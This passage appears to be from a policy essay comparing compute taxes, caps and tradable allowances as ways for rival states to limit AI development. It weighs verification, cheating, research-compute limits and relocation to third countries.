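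Developers' beliefs about harm still matter under a charge per chip if developers bear some of the harm themselves. Those who expect less harm then buy more chips at the same price, so officials would be uncertain about demand. If these optimists also take fewer precautions, the developers who buy the most chips do the most harm per chip. This positive covariance between harm per chip and demand favours a cap. The covariance is probably weaker when the harm falls mainly on a foreign state, because developers then have little reason to hold back, however dangerous they think their chips are.

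### Allowances, permits and research limits

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for compute. Bornstein and Bedi want AI companies to waste less electricity, and smaller companies and universities to profit from being efficient. They did not design the scheme for security, and some features that suit their goals would weaken a compute limit between rivals.

Many carbon markets give out allowances free, and Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways of doing so. "Grandfathering" gives each company a fraction of its past use, which would reward developers for buying chips before the agreement's baseline year. "Benchmarking" gives each company an amount based on its current output and an efficiency standard. If the standard stays the same and output triples, total allowances triple. That may be acceptable if the aim is efficiency, but it doesn't limit a rival's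 compute. Efficiency can also be dangerous between rivals, because it lets a state do more with the chips it is allowed.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes permits under a fixed total for high-risk training runs. Developers that pass independent safety evaluations would need fewer permits per unit of compute. This rewards caution, but it gives governments another way to cheat. If a government gave its own developers a risk rating of 0.5 instead of 1, a million permits would cover two million units of compute. A rival state would have to check the ratings as well as the chips. Christoph acknowledges that compute isn't the same as harm, and that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold.

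Carbon trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. But as felipecalerof points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a calculation in a leading company's research is more dangerous than one in a start-up. Free trade in compute allowances could therefore move compute from start-ups to the companies that worry the other state most.

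The blog post therefore recommends limiting the compute that each company uses for research. A hard cap would guard against sudden dangers such as losing control of an AI system. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with their research compute, to slow changes that society needs time to adapt to. A separate limit on each training run would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model. Final training runs account for about a tenth of research compute, so limiting those runs alone would not restrict most of the search for better algorithms.

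This combination of a levy and a cap targets the source of the danger more closely than a limit on all chips, and it lets companies go on serving customers. It is also much harder to verify from abroad. The same chips can serve customers or run experiments, so a company that uses half its compute for customers could roughly double its research without buying more chips. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, whereas under a cap on total compute they would only need to count them. felipecalerof recognises that companies might label research as customer service or split into several firms, and suggests checking their internal records. That may work for a national regulator, but a rival state would have less reason to trust the records.

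A cap on each company also mainly restrains the leaders, which lets others catch up. One objection is that China won't slow down. The post replies that an agreement may become possible later, or that America's lead may grow enough for it to act alone. That lead would have to be large. In Gan's model of the two countries, a leader with a six-month lead loses it after 12 months if it stops research while the follower continues.

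### The case against taxing compute

The economist Brian Albrecht rejects compute taxes altogether in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He is mainly answering people who want to slow automation or raise money for workers who lose their jobs. Some of his objections are weaker when the tax is meant to prevent harm between states.

Under standard economic theory, governments should tax final products rather than inputs such as compute, which is used in products from medicines to weather forecasts. They should also avoid taxing capital, such as data centres. Both rules are about raising money without distorting the economy, whereas a corrective levy is meant to change what people buy. Albrecht accepts that such a tax should equal the harm to others. He also objects that a compute tax would raise little revenue, but that doesn't matter if the aim is restraint.

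His point about benefits to others does apply here. If each chip helps people outside the sale, for example by teaching the industry how to make cheaper ones, the levy should be lower. A benefit of $3,000 per chip would reduce the best levy in the base case from $14,000 to $12,000. But some of those lessons reach the rival. In Gan's model of the two countries, knowledge that spreads from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start, so the apparent public benefit at home may be part of the harm.

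Albrecht is sceptical of arguments from external harm in general, because people can claim such harms to justify any policy they like. The warning is fair for chips, since nobody has measured the harm slope, and it applies to caps and bans as much as to levies.

Every instrument also needs a definition of the compute it covers. A narrow definition encourages companies to relabel what they use, and a broad one covers phones and games consoles. Governments can reduce these problems by covering only specialised AI chips above a performance limit, as American export rules do, but developers might then turn to large numbers of ordinary chips.

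Albrecht's strongest objection here is that computing can move. If America alone taxes it, developers can train their models in Canada or the Gulf states. An agreement between the United States and China would remove the advantage of moving between them, but not of moving to a third country. A cap on chips within each country's borders has the same gap, so a tax or a cap would have to apply to a developer's compute wherever it was, or the other countries that could host it would have to join.
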